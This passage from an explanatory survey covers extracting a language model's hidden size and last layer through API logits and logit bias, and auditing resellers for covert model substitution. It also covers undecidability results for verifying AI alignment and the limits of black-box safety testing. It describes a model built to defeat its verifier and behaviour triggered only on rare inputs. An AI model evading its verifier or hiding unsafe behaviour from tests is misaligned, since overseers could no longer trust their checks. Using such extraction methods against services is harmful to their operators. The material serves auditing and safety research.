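Frontier language models are far outside these limits. The largest network in the experiments above had about 1.25 million parameters and classified 52% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, well below what modern image classifiers achieve. Language models have billions of parameters or more, and most use smooth activation functions. They are also transformers, which multiply some of their internal values by others, so their outputs wouldn't be piecewise linear even with ReLU units. Users send text, which can't be changed by arbitrarily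 small amounts, so an attacker can't take the small steps that every method here requires. Many services also choose words partly at random. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list transformers and text as open problems. Researchers have recovered the last layer of some language models, but they used a method that doesn't involve kinks.

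## Inferring a model's architecture, size and identity

An investigator who can't recover a network's weights may still be able to learn how many layers it has, or whether it is the model its operator advertises. These questions have few possible answers, so answering them can take far fewer queries than copying the whole network.

### Learning from known networks

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Seong Joon Oh and colleagues trained a classifier that takes the outputs of other classifiers as its input. They first trained 10,000 networks to read handwritten digits, which took about five minutes per network. They varied the architecture, training method and training data, and discarded any network below 98% accuracy. They recorded twelve attributes for each remaining network, such as the number of layers of each type and the optimisation algorithm.

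They then sent the same 100 images to 5,000 of these networks. Each network returned ten probabilities per image, or 1,000 numbers in all. Oh and colleagues trained another network, which they call a metamodel, to predict the twelve attributes from these numbers, and tested it on 1,000 networks that it had not seen. In a second version, they also used the gradients of the known networks to design 100 images that would bring out the differences. The target still only had to answer queries. The table gives the accuracy for some of the attributes:

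| Attribute | Guessing | Ordinary images | Designed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the network uses max pooling | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Which part of the data it learned from | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Optimisation algorithm | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Number of parameters, in eight ranges | 12.5% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| Whether it combines several networks | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

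Oh and colleagues designed an image that networks with max pooling tend to classify as "1" and networks without it as "0". The label a network gave this single image correctly showed whether it used max pooling 94.8% of the time.

Labels are much less informative on ordinary images. With only the most likely digit for each of the 100 images, average accuracy fell to 39.5%, because good digit classifiers nearly always agree on that digit. They disagree more about the least likely digit, and a metamodel that received only those labels reached 54.4%.

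The method assumes that the target resembles the known networks. To test this, Oh and colleagues trained a metamodel on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four. It could not get the number of layers right because "four" was not among its possible answers, but on the other attributes it kept about 81% of its usual advantage over guessing. When the target's optimisation algorithm and batch size (the number of examples per training step) were both new, it kept 70%. All these targets were still digit classifiers with the same basic design. A metamodel always picks one of the answers it was built with, so its answer would be meaningless for an entirely different kind of target.

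Oh and colleagues also assumed that the investigator knows which dataset the target was trained on. *DREAM* (2024) drops this assumption. It trains the known networks on images in several styles that share labels with the target, and looks for patterns in the networks' outputs that don't depend on the style.

For larger image classifiers, Oh and colleagues used 19 published networks from five architecture families instead of training their own. With 100 queries, the metamodel predicted the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Using the predicted family made adversarial examples slightly more effective. The classifiers misclassified 85.7% of the examples made for that family, compared with 82.2% of those made for several families at once.

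### Counting hidden dimensions

Nobody could afford to train thousands of large language models for comparison, but the structure of a typical language model's last layer reveals the model's width.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every token that could come next. There may be 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but the model computes all their logits from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix:

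$$z = W h$$

$W$ has one row for each token and one column for each number in $h$. The length of $h$ is the model's hidden size. Here is a model with five tokens and a hidden size of two, with its logits for three prompts:

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt A, $h=(1,2)$ | Prompt B, $h=(3,1)$ | Prompt C, $h=(2,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
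| 4 | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The investigator sees only the logits. Every number under C equals the number under B minus the number under A. The logits for any further prompt would also be a multiple of A plus a multiple of B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of columns in which none can be built from the others in this way. Here the rank stays at two however many prompts the investigator sends, so the hidden size is two. In general, the rank can't exceed the hidden size, and it reaches the hidden size if the prompts are varied enough and no column of $W$ is redundant.

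Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of others. Investigators instead calculate the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) and came within one of the true hidden size on five. For GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768, they got 757 and found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

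The same table reveals the last layer, up to a symmetry. In the example, the investigator can take columns A and B as the matrix, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1) and so on. With hidden vectors of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), this matrix produces exactly the observed logits. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W h = (W G)(G^{-1} h),$$

so the logits can't show which version the model uses. This leaves more undetermined than the order and scale of units in a ReLU network, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to go on to the layer before.

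### Getting the logits from a service

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. But in early 2024, OpenAI's service returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens.

Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 6 and a rare token has a logit of −3. A user who adds 10 to the rare token's logit raises it to 7, which brings the token into the top five. The two log probabilities now differ by 1, since softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits. Subtracting the added 10 gives −9, the true difference between the logits. One query can measure four rare tokens, with the most likely token as the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer queries, because the number of tokens measured need only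 be slightly larger than the hidden size.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

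OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right, but asked the researchers not to publish two of them. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had meanwhile measured another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because faulty outputs can only raise the count and developers usually choose powers of two. The measurement supports the upper limit, but the guess is less certain because some models have other sizes. For example, babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions, which isn't a power of two.

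They also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, like most known models with a hidden size of 4,096. This inference is weaker still, and they point out that the total number of parameters could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token.

Logits can also identify the model that produced them. In the example, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, so a list that begins 1, 2, 4 can't come from that model. Finlayson and colleagues tested an output from a version of a small open model saved during training, and it fitted only that version, not the ones saved just before and after. The same method can help diagnose updates. If a service's logits change but still satisfy the old relations, the operator may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers.

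OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. One defense is to forbid users from combining logit bias with log probabilities. Users can still find a logit by raising a token's bias until the model outputs that token, but the best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Removing logit bias altogether stops every method that Finlayson and colleagues knew of. An operator can also mislead investigators by adding false dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this technique to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

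What an investigator can learn now depends on the service. Cai, Shi and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025 for *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 log probabilities per token, Google's Vertex AI returned five, and Anthropic and Mistral returned none. Several major providers had removed or restricted the logit bias. With only text, an investigator can't build the table of logits, but may still be able to check whether a service runs the model it claims to run.

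### Why a model's own answer is weak evidence

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it what it is. Cai and colleagues tried this on open models whose identity they knew. The models gave at most the name of their family and developer. When asked for technical details, such as their number of parameters, they were right less than 5% of the time. So a customer who pays for a model with 70 billion parameters and gets one with 8 billion from the same family would not find out by asking.

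An operator can easily fake even the family name by putting hidden instructions in front of every conversation. Cai and colleagues gave three models the instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI." The models then identified themselves correctly much less often, although one sometimes replied that it came from Mistral, not Meta. An operator could also recognise questions about the model's identity and pass them to the advertised model, while a cheaper one handles everything else.

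Benchmark scores don't reliably identify a model either, because a cheaper version may score almost the same. Operators often save money by quantising a model, which means rounding its weights to take up less memory. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge benchmark, and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

Comparing answers word for word fails because two copies of the same model can give different answers. Cai and colleagues set services and their own copies of the models to choose the most likely token every time, but across 100 prompts the outputs never matched exactly. Small differences in hardware and software can change a token, and every later token depends on it.

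### Comparing samples of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare distributions of answers, since exact matches are too much to expect. They send the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then test whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do.

Suppose the reference answers a question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the service says "yes" 60% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two answers from the service with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.58. The measure of difference, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

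$$0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18.$$

It would be zero if the service also said "yes" 90% of the time. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. Two samples from the same model also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the tester can shuffle the answers from both sources together many times and recalculate the measure each time. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester reports a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

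With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It almost always detected a completely different model, but within the Llama family it distinguished an 8-billion-parameter model from a 70-billion-parameter one 75% of the time.

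In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine companies. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights and lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost at most a dollar. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose his role and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

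A failed test shows that the distributions differ, but not why. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from the reference about as much as Llama-3 8B differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yet Perplexity may not have swapped the model. In one example, three of its answers gave a book the same publisher and year, while the reference's answers varied. Choosing tokens less randomly would have this effect even with the right weights.

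The test also loses power quickly if the operator substitutes another model only some of the time. If the service in the yes-or-no example uses the substitute for 20% of its answers, 84% of all its answers are "yes", and the discrepancy falls from 0.18 to 0.0072, a twenty-fifth of its value under full substitution. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised model into those of the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised model, the test reported a substitution about as rarely as it would if there were none. On smaller models, its power was below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised version, much worse than Gao and colleagues reported.

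An operator could also notice an auditor who keeps sending the same prompts. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send each prompt only once and use prompts like those of ordinary users. For each prompt, they generate many answers on their own copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). They rank these answers and the service's answer by how unlikely their tokens are under the copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank. At least 40 of 50 service answers would then fall in the less likely half in only about one in 80,000 audits. Zhu and colleagues report higher power than the earlier test in every setting they tried, including partial substitution.

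### Honest services that differ

Both tests assume that the auditor knows how an honest service would run the model. But providers choose their own temperature (which controls how random the output is), add default instructions, or penalise repeated words, and they rarely document this. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, treats all such choices as honest and tries to detect substitution despite them.

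Its premise is that a provider's settings affect all the answers, while occasional substitution affects only some. The auditor measures how unlikely each answer is under a local copy of the model, compared with the copy's own typical output. They then adjust the copy's temperature until the answers are, on average, no more unlikely than expected, which cancels most of the effect of the settings. Next, they count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more unlikely than expected. To set the limit on this count, they run the copy with 16 to 19 plausible settings and take the most permissive result.

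The researchers tested this on 26 endpoints that they considered honest and on simulated services that used a cheaper model for 10% of requests. The results for 200 requests, with the main substitute for each model, were:

| Advertised model | Length of answers | Substitution detected | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | up to 30 tokens | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | up to 400 tokens | 69% | 0.2% |
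| Gemma-4-31B | up to 30 tokens | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | up to 400 tokens | 100% | 6.9% |

TokenRhythm adapted the tests by Gao and Zhu and their colleagues to accept the same range of settings as honest. With short answers, this change removed all the tests' statistical power, and they detected none of the substitutions. The comparison would be worth repeating independently, since TokenRhythm adapted the rival tests itself.

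The new test also misses some substitutions. The main substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider. When the researchers took the same release from the developer's own platform, the test with longer answers never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

### Closed models and resellers

Nobody outside the developer has a local copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Many customers reach these models through relays, which are resellers that forward requests. An auditor can test whether a relay behaves like the developer's official service, but this can't show what the official service runs.

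*KBF* (2026) tests whether a relay has substituted another model for the one it claims to serve. It uses questions at the edge of the claimed model's knowledge, somewhat as owners of image classifiers use points near the decision boundary. The auditor keeps questions that the official service answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. If the relay gets too many of these wrong, the test reports a substitution. Across 16 endpoints from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. That is too few checks to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a test with a rate of 17% would raise none in 16 checks about one time in twenty.

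A relay may recognise some test questions and send only those to the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore tests each question separately and combines the results so that a few strong discrepancies count even if most questions show none. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute model and tries to identify that model. Like the metamodel for digit classifiers, its method can identify only models on its list of candidates.

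*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies a relay that starts a conversation with the advertised model and switches to another partway through. The new model then continues from text the advertised one wrote, and can adopt its identity. The proposed test sends the same conversation history to the official service and compares its continuations with the relay's. It detected 81% of switches between closed models and 90% to 100% between models the researchers ran themselves, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The relay can make detection harder by switching later and leaving more of the advertised model's text in the conversation.

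## What no procedure can decide about a program

An auditor who suspects a relay of swapping models would learn much more from its code than from its answers. But code doesn't settle every question. Three different obstacles can keep an investigator from finding out what a program will do, and people often confuse them:

- Finite evidence: someone who only runs a program can try finitely many inputs, and the program may behave differently on an untested one. Moore's result about unknown machines is of this kind.
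- Undecidability: no algorithm answers the question correctly for every program, even with the code and unlimited time.
- Intractability: an algorithm would always find the answer, but it would take too long, like trying every combination of a long lock.

Reading the code can make up for missing evidence, for example by revealing a master password that no test would have found. A faster computer can make some intractable questions practical to answer, but neither it nor access to the code can make an undecidable question decidable.

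### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

Undecidability results concern Turing machines, the idealised computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. According to the entry *Turing Machines* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these machines have unlimited memory and time, so if no Turing machine can compute a function, no computer that people could build can either. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can.

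The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. D loops forever if H's answer is yes, and stops if it is no. When D is given its own code, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

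In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. He stated it for the sets of numbers that programs generate, but textbooks usually state it for the functions they compute. Here a program's function also specifies which inputs make the program run forever. If at least one program's function has a certain property and at least one program's function lacks it, then no algorithm can take the code of any program and always decide correctly whether its function has that property.

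The usual proof shows that an algorithm for P would also solve the halting problem. Take the property of sorting every list correctly, and suppose a program C could detect it from the code. To find out whether some program *a* stops on an input *i*, write a new program T with two steps:

1. Run *a* on *i* and ignore the result.
2. Sort the list that T received, using merge sort, and return it.

If *a* stops on *i*, T always reaches the second step and sorts correctly. If *a* runs forever, T never returns anything. C needs only T's code, so its answer would show whether *a* stops on *i* without anyone running T. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so C can't exist.

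The same argument works for any other property P, with a program whose function has P in place of merge sort. It assumes that a program that never returns anything lacks P, as is true for sorting. If such a program has P, the argument applies to the property of lacking P. The result then also covers P, because an algorithm that decides whether a program has P also decides whether it lacks P.

### What the theorem covers

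Rice's theorem applies to questions about what a program computes, but not to questions about how someone wrote it or how long it runs:

| Question about a program | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|
| Does it stop on input 0? | Yes |
| Does it return 0 on every input? | Yes |
| Is it functionally equivalent to merge sort? | Yes |
| Is its code shorter than 1,000 characters? | No, this depends on the text |
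| Does it stop on input 0 within 1,000 steps? | No, equivalent programs can differ in speed |
| Does it compute something that a program can compute? | No, the answer is always yes |

Anyone with the diagrams of two finite-state machines can decide whether they are equivalent by comparing their minimal machines, but no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College contrast properties of a machine's function with structural questions, such as whether a machine ever uses more than 500 cells of its tape on a given input. An algorithm can answer this question because a machine confined to 500 cells has only finitely many combinations of tape contents, head position and state. If it stays within those cells for more steps than there are combinations, it has repeated one and will loop within them forever.

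Other questions outside the theorem are still undecidable. For example, the theorem doesn't cover whether a program ever executes line 12, because that depends on how the program is written. But a general method for answering this question would solve the halting problem, because a programmer could put a program's only stop instruction on line 12.

Considering only programs that always stop doesn't help much. Rice proved that the theorem still holds for them if the property concerns the set of all their outputs. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run *a* on *i* for *n* steps, and return 1 if *a* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, so we can find its output for *n* = 7 by running it. But it returns 1 for some *n* exactly when *a* stops on *i*, so no algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it ever returns 1.

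If a program ever outputs 1, someone who keeps trying larger numbers will eventually see it, but if it never does, they may never be able to confirm that. Rice conjectured that every such one-sided test of a program's set of outputs amounts to waiting for some finite collection of outputs to appear, and mathematicians later proved this.

### Detecting viruses

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, applied this kind of reasoning to security. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs with copies of itself, which may change as they spread. Suppose a detector D could examine any program's code and correctly report whether it is a virus. *Cure of Computer Viruses*, on Cohen's website, outlines a program that runs D on its own code, then infects other programs if D reports that it is harmless and infects nothing if D reports a virus. D is wrong in both cases. If D never finishes,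 the program waits forever and infects nothing, so D has failed to classify a harmless program.

The maker of D could add this program to a list of exceptions, but the same construction would then produce another program that defeats the new detector. The proof shows that every detector fails on some program, but not that it fails often. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice. A detector can also avoid one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a computer that blocked every program able to alter other programs would stop every virus, but it would also block most software updates.

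### Guessing correctly without knowing it

These proofs apply to someone who has the program's code. In the 1960s E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve from examples alone, given unlimited time. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) dates Gold's definition to 1964, and *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) treats his 1967 paper as the start of four decades of research.

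Suppose a box computes an unknown function of whole numbers, and a learner sees its outputs for 0, 1, 2 and so on. After each output, the learner guesses a program. If the guesses eventually settle permanently on one correct program, the learner has identified the function in the limit.

This is possible for every primitive recursive function, meaning one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. Such programs always stop, and a computer can list them all. The learner always guesses the first program on the list that reproduces every output so far. Suppose the list begins with "return 0", "return *n*" and "return *n*²", and the box returns 0, 1 and 4 for inputs 0, 1 and 2. The output 1 eliminates "return 0", and the output 4 eliminates "return *n*". If the box computes *n*², the learner will never change its guess again. In general,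 the learner eventually eliminates every wrong program ahead of the correct one, then keeps the correct one because it matches every output.

The learner can never announce that it has finished, though. The function

$$n^2 + n(n-1)(n-2)$$

also begins with 0, 1 and 4 but continues with 15 instead of 9. After any number of outputs, some other primitive recursive function fits them all and differs on the next. L* could stop only because a teacher confirmed its last diagram.

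No learner can identify every computable function that is defined on all inputs. Working through a list fails because no computer can list programs for all these functions without including some that run forever, and the learner could wait forever for an output from one of those. Other methods fail too. As *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* explains, such proofs use diagonalisation, which here means constructing a function to defeat a given learner. An opponent who has the learner's program can do it like this:

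1. Start with an output of 0 and note the learner's guess.
2. Simulate the learner on two continuations, one with only 0s and one with only 1s. The current guess can't be right for both, so a learner that identifies every function must change it at some point in at least one of them.
3. Search both continuations for such a change, and make the outputs up to that point part of the function.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new guess.

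The opponent follows a fixed procedure that determines every output after finitely many steps, so the function is computable. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often. The function needn't be primitive recursive, because the length of each search isn't known in advance.

The examples a learner sees also limit what it can identify. According to the encyclopedia entry *Language identification in the limit*, a learner given only strings that belong to a language can identify every finite language, but not every language that a finite-state machine can recognise. Suppose the learner sees A, AA and AAA and guesses that the language is "any number of As". If the language contains only those three strings, no further example will correct the mistake.

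### From Rice's theorem to AI alignment

Alignment means, roughly, that an AI system does what people intend it to do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that no general method can verify it. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI model is a computer program.
2. Another program, the judge, takes any input and output and either accepts or rejects the output. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input.
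3. The judge accepts at least one output for every input, and rejects at least one output for some input. So some programs are aligned and some are not.
4. Alignment depends only on a model's outputs. If two models compute the same function, they are either both aligned or both misaligned.

Rice's theorem then applies to alignment, so no algorithm can decide for every AI model whether it is aligned. Melo and colleagues also describe a model designed to defeat a given verifier, much like Cohen's virus. It runs the verifier on its own code and, if the verifier approves the code, produces an unacceptable output.

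The judge is a strong assumption, because someone would have to write human values down as a program, a problem that Melo and colleagues set aside. The definition of alignment also depends only on outputs, so a model with a hostile goal that never affected its outputs would count as aligned.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is about every possible model, and a developer usually wants to know about one. For a single program, an algorithm that gives the right answer always exists. Suppose a program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it will ever stop, but either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. Finding out which is difficult, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. Rice remarked that special methods would exist for particular functions. Programmers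 can prove, for example, that a particular merge sort works. A verifier could also answer "don't know" about some programs and be right about all the others.

Melo and colleagues accept this. They conclude that developers should build models whose alignment they can prove, instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones.

### Programs that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a stronger conclusion about AGI, defined as a system that can run any computation and rewrite itself without limit. The preprint models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. It proves that, for a certain class of rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping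 that status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can determine in advance whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after the next step, unless its behaviour has stopped changing.

This doesn't follow, because the theorem also covers programs that may already be unsafe. In the preprint's own example, a program has the required property if it returns a result on every input. The modification keeps the program's result for input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. No modified program has the property, so any program that has it now will predictably lose it.

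For other modifications the inference is correct. Suppose a program counts as safe if it returns a result on input 0, and the modified program does on each input *n* what the old one did on *n* + 1. The modified program is then safe only if the old one returns a result on 1. This doesn't follow from the old program being safe, and no algorithm can decide it for every program. But someone approving one particular update needs an answer only for that update.

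### Reverse engineering a neural circuit

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) applies Rice's theorem to neuroscience. It models a circuit as a network of nodes. Each node stores a value and updates it based on that value, the values of connected nodes, and sometimes an external input.

In their view, a copy of the circuit's input-output behaviour isn't enough, because it leaves out how the circuit computes. They start from the idea that someone who understands a system can fix it. So they require an investigator to write a program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that would produce it, or reports that no small enough set exists. Each intervention changes what one node computes at one moment. A limit on the program's length keeps the investigator from storing a table of every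 possible intervention and its effect.

Gurushankar and Grover prove that no algorithm can produce a program that finds the smallest set of interventions needed to give a circuit a desired behaviour, if the algorithm must work for every circuit. This holds even with a complete description of the circuit and no limit on the program's length. The smallest set is empty exactly when the circuit already has the desired behaviour, so the program's output would show whether it does. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every circuit.

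The proof requires nodes that can store infinitely many values. A single number with unlimited digits can hold everything on a Turing machine's tape, so such circuits can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Gurushankar and Grover also show that if each node has only finitely many possible values, the circuits are equivalent to finite-state machines, and the proof no longer applies. Real neurons are noisy, so they probably cannot store numbers with unlimited precision.

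Some circuits are easy to reverse engineer by this definition. In one example, a message travels along the diagonal of a square grid of nodes, and the task is to redirect it to another node. A short program can do this for a grid of any size by connecting the new destination to the diagonal. To reach node (8, 5), for example, the message travels three steps from (5, 5). The brain's reward network is much harder. Gurushankar and Grover point out that researchers don't know what its nodes compute, and that the smallest intervention can depend on this. In their simplified example, one intervention is enough if a region sends the difference of two signals to both of its targets, but two may be necessary if it sends one target the ratio of the signals instead.

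### Finite networks

An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, so it always stops. As Melo and colleagues note, someone could run it on every possible input and have the judge check each output. Alignment, as they define it, is therefore decidable for such a network. But checking every input is impractical, because even a small colour image has far too many possible versions.

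Gumbau Mezquita objects that decidability for one finite system isn't enough, because an AGI would need a guarantee that covers every finite configuration it might run on. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can provide such guarantees in general. This limit matters for a system that may end up on unknown hardware, but a developer certifying one network on known hardware doesn't need such a general guarantee.

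Someone who has the weights can do better than trying every input. A ReLU network is linear for each combination of on and off units, so standard methods can quickly determine whether any input that produces a given combination breaks a simple rule, such as a limit on the output. But a network with 300 hidden units can have up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

No method is likely to be fast for every network. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If someone has found an input that breaks the rule, anyone can confirm it by running the network once. Finding one can be as hard as solving an arbitrary logic puzzle, because ReLU units can do logic. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then

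$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

is 1 only when both are 1, which is the logical "and". The expression $1-x$ gives "not", and these two are enough to build any logical formula. A few more units can detect inputs between 0 and 1, so that they don't count as solutions. A method that could quickly tell whether any valid input makes such a network output 1 could quickly tell whether any formula has a solution, which is the classic NP-complete problem.

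Großmann also cites a 2026 result showing that, for a simplified type of transformer, the memory needed to verify simple properties can grow exponentially with the size of the model. He stresses that these results concern the worst case, and that particular systems and properties may be much easier to verify. For example, if a developer checks a model only on small changes to one photograph, many units stay on or stay off throughout, so the verifier can ignore most combinations of on and off units.

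### Systems designed for proof

Melo and colleagues suggest adding a filter to the model. The judge checks each output before the system releases it, and the system replaces any rejected output with an acceptable one. The whole system is then aligned by their definition, so nobody has to find out whether the network inside it is aligned. But the filter takes extra computing time, and the replacement may be useless. Developers would also still need a judge, which is the hardest part.

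A filter works only if the model stops and produces an output. A language model that runs in a loop as an agent might never stop, so Melo and colleagues propose a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. They also claim that a guarantee of stopping makes alignment decidable. This is true if the size of the inputs is also limited, but false otherwise. The program that runs *a* for *n* steps always stops, yet no algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it will ever return 1. A counter and a limit on the input at each step would together be enough to make alignment decidable.

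A related proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Großmann objects that its guarantees are only as good as the definition and the model of the world. For instance, a proof that a delivery robot always slows down near people may assume that its sensors detect everyone in its path.

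## What a finite number of tests can show, and what the code adds

Most AI models have no proof of safety, so developers test them by sending many inputs and checking the outputs for dangerous behaviour. Whether they find it depends on how often it occurs and how many tests they run.

Suppose the behaviour occurs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the tester picks test inputs at random and independently. One test misses the behaviour with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so $m$ tests all miss it with probability

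$$(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

For a behaviour that occurs on one input in 10,000, this gives:

| Tests | Chance that all of them miss it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

If a behaviour occurs on one input in 10,000, then 10,000 random tests trigger it once on average, but some sets of 10,000 tests trigger it two or three times, and 37% of all such sets never trigger it. The tester needs 29,956 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In general, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs trigger the behaviour, the number of tests needed is about $3/\varepsilon$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

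If a behaviour never appears in 30,000 tests, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, a frequency above one in 10,000. They can't rule out a frequency of one in a million, since 30,000 tests would miss a behaviour that rare 97% of the time. In a service that answers 10 million requests a day, it would occur about ten times a day.

### When tests don't resemble use

The calculation assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the model's later inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. Suppose snow appears in one test scene in 10,000 and the car always misjudges it. A driver in a snowy region may meet snow on half of all trips, so the car would fail on half of that driver's trips. Passing 10,000 tests without a failure is weak evidence against that failure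 rate.

A tester who suspects that snow triggers the fault needs far fewer tests. If half of the test scenes contain snow, ten tests miss the fault less than 0.1% of the time. The figure of 30,000 applies to a tester who doesn't know what to look for.

Similar tests are less informative than the same number of varied tests. If someone writes 100 questions and rewords each 100 times, they have 10,000 tests. But if the behaviour depends on a question's subject and not on its wording, these are no better than 100 tests, which would miss a behaviour that affects one subject in 10,000 about 99% of the time.

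Srivastava's preprint, from February 2026, calculates how wrong an estimate of risk can be when tests and use differ. Some inputs, called triggers, make the model behave unsafely, and on all others it behaves exactly like a safe model. Triggers make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs and a larger fraction $\delta$ of the inputs in use. The average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is higher on triggers by $L$. If the evaluator draws $m$ test inputs at random and knows nothing about the inputs in use, then for either the safe model or the unsafe one the expected error in the estimated risk is at least

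$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

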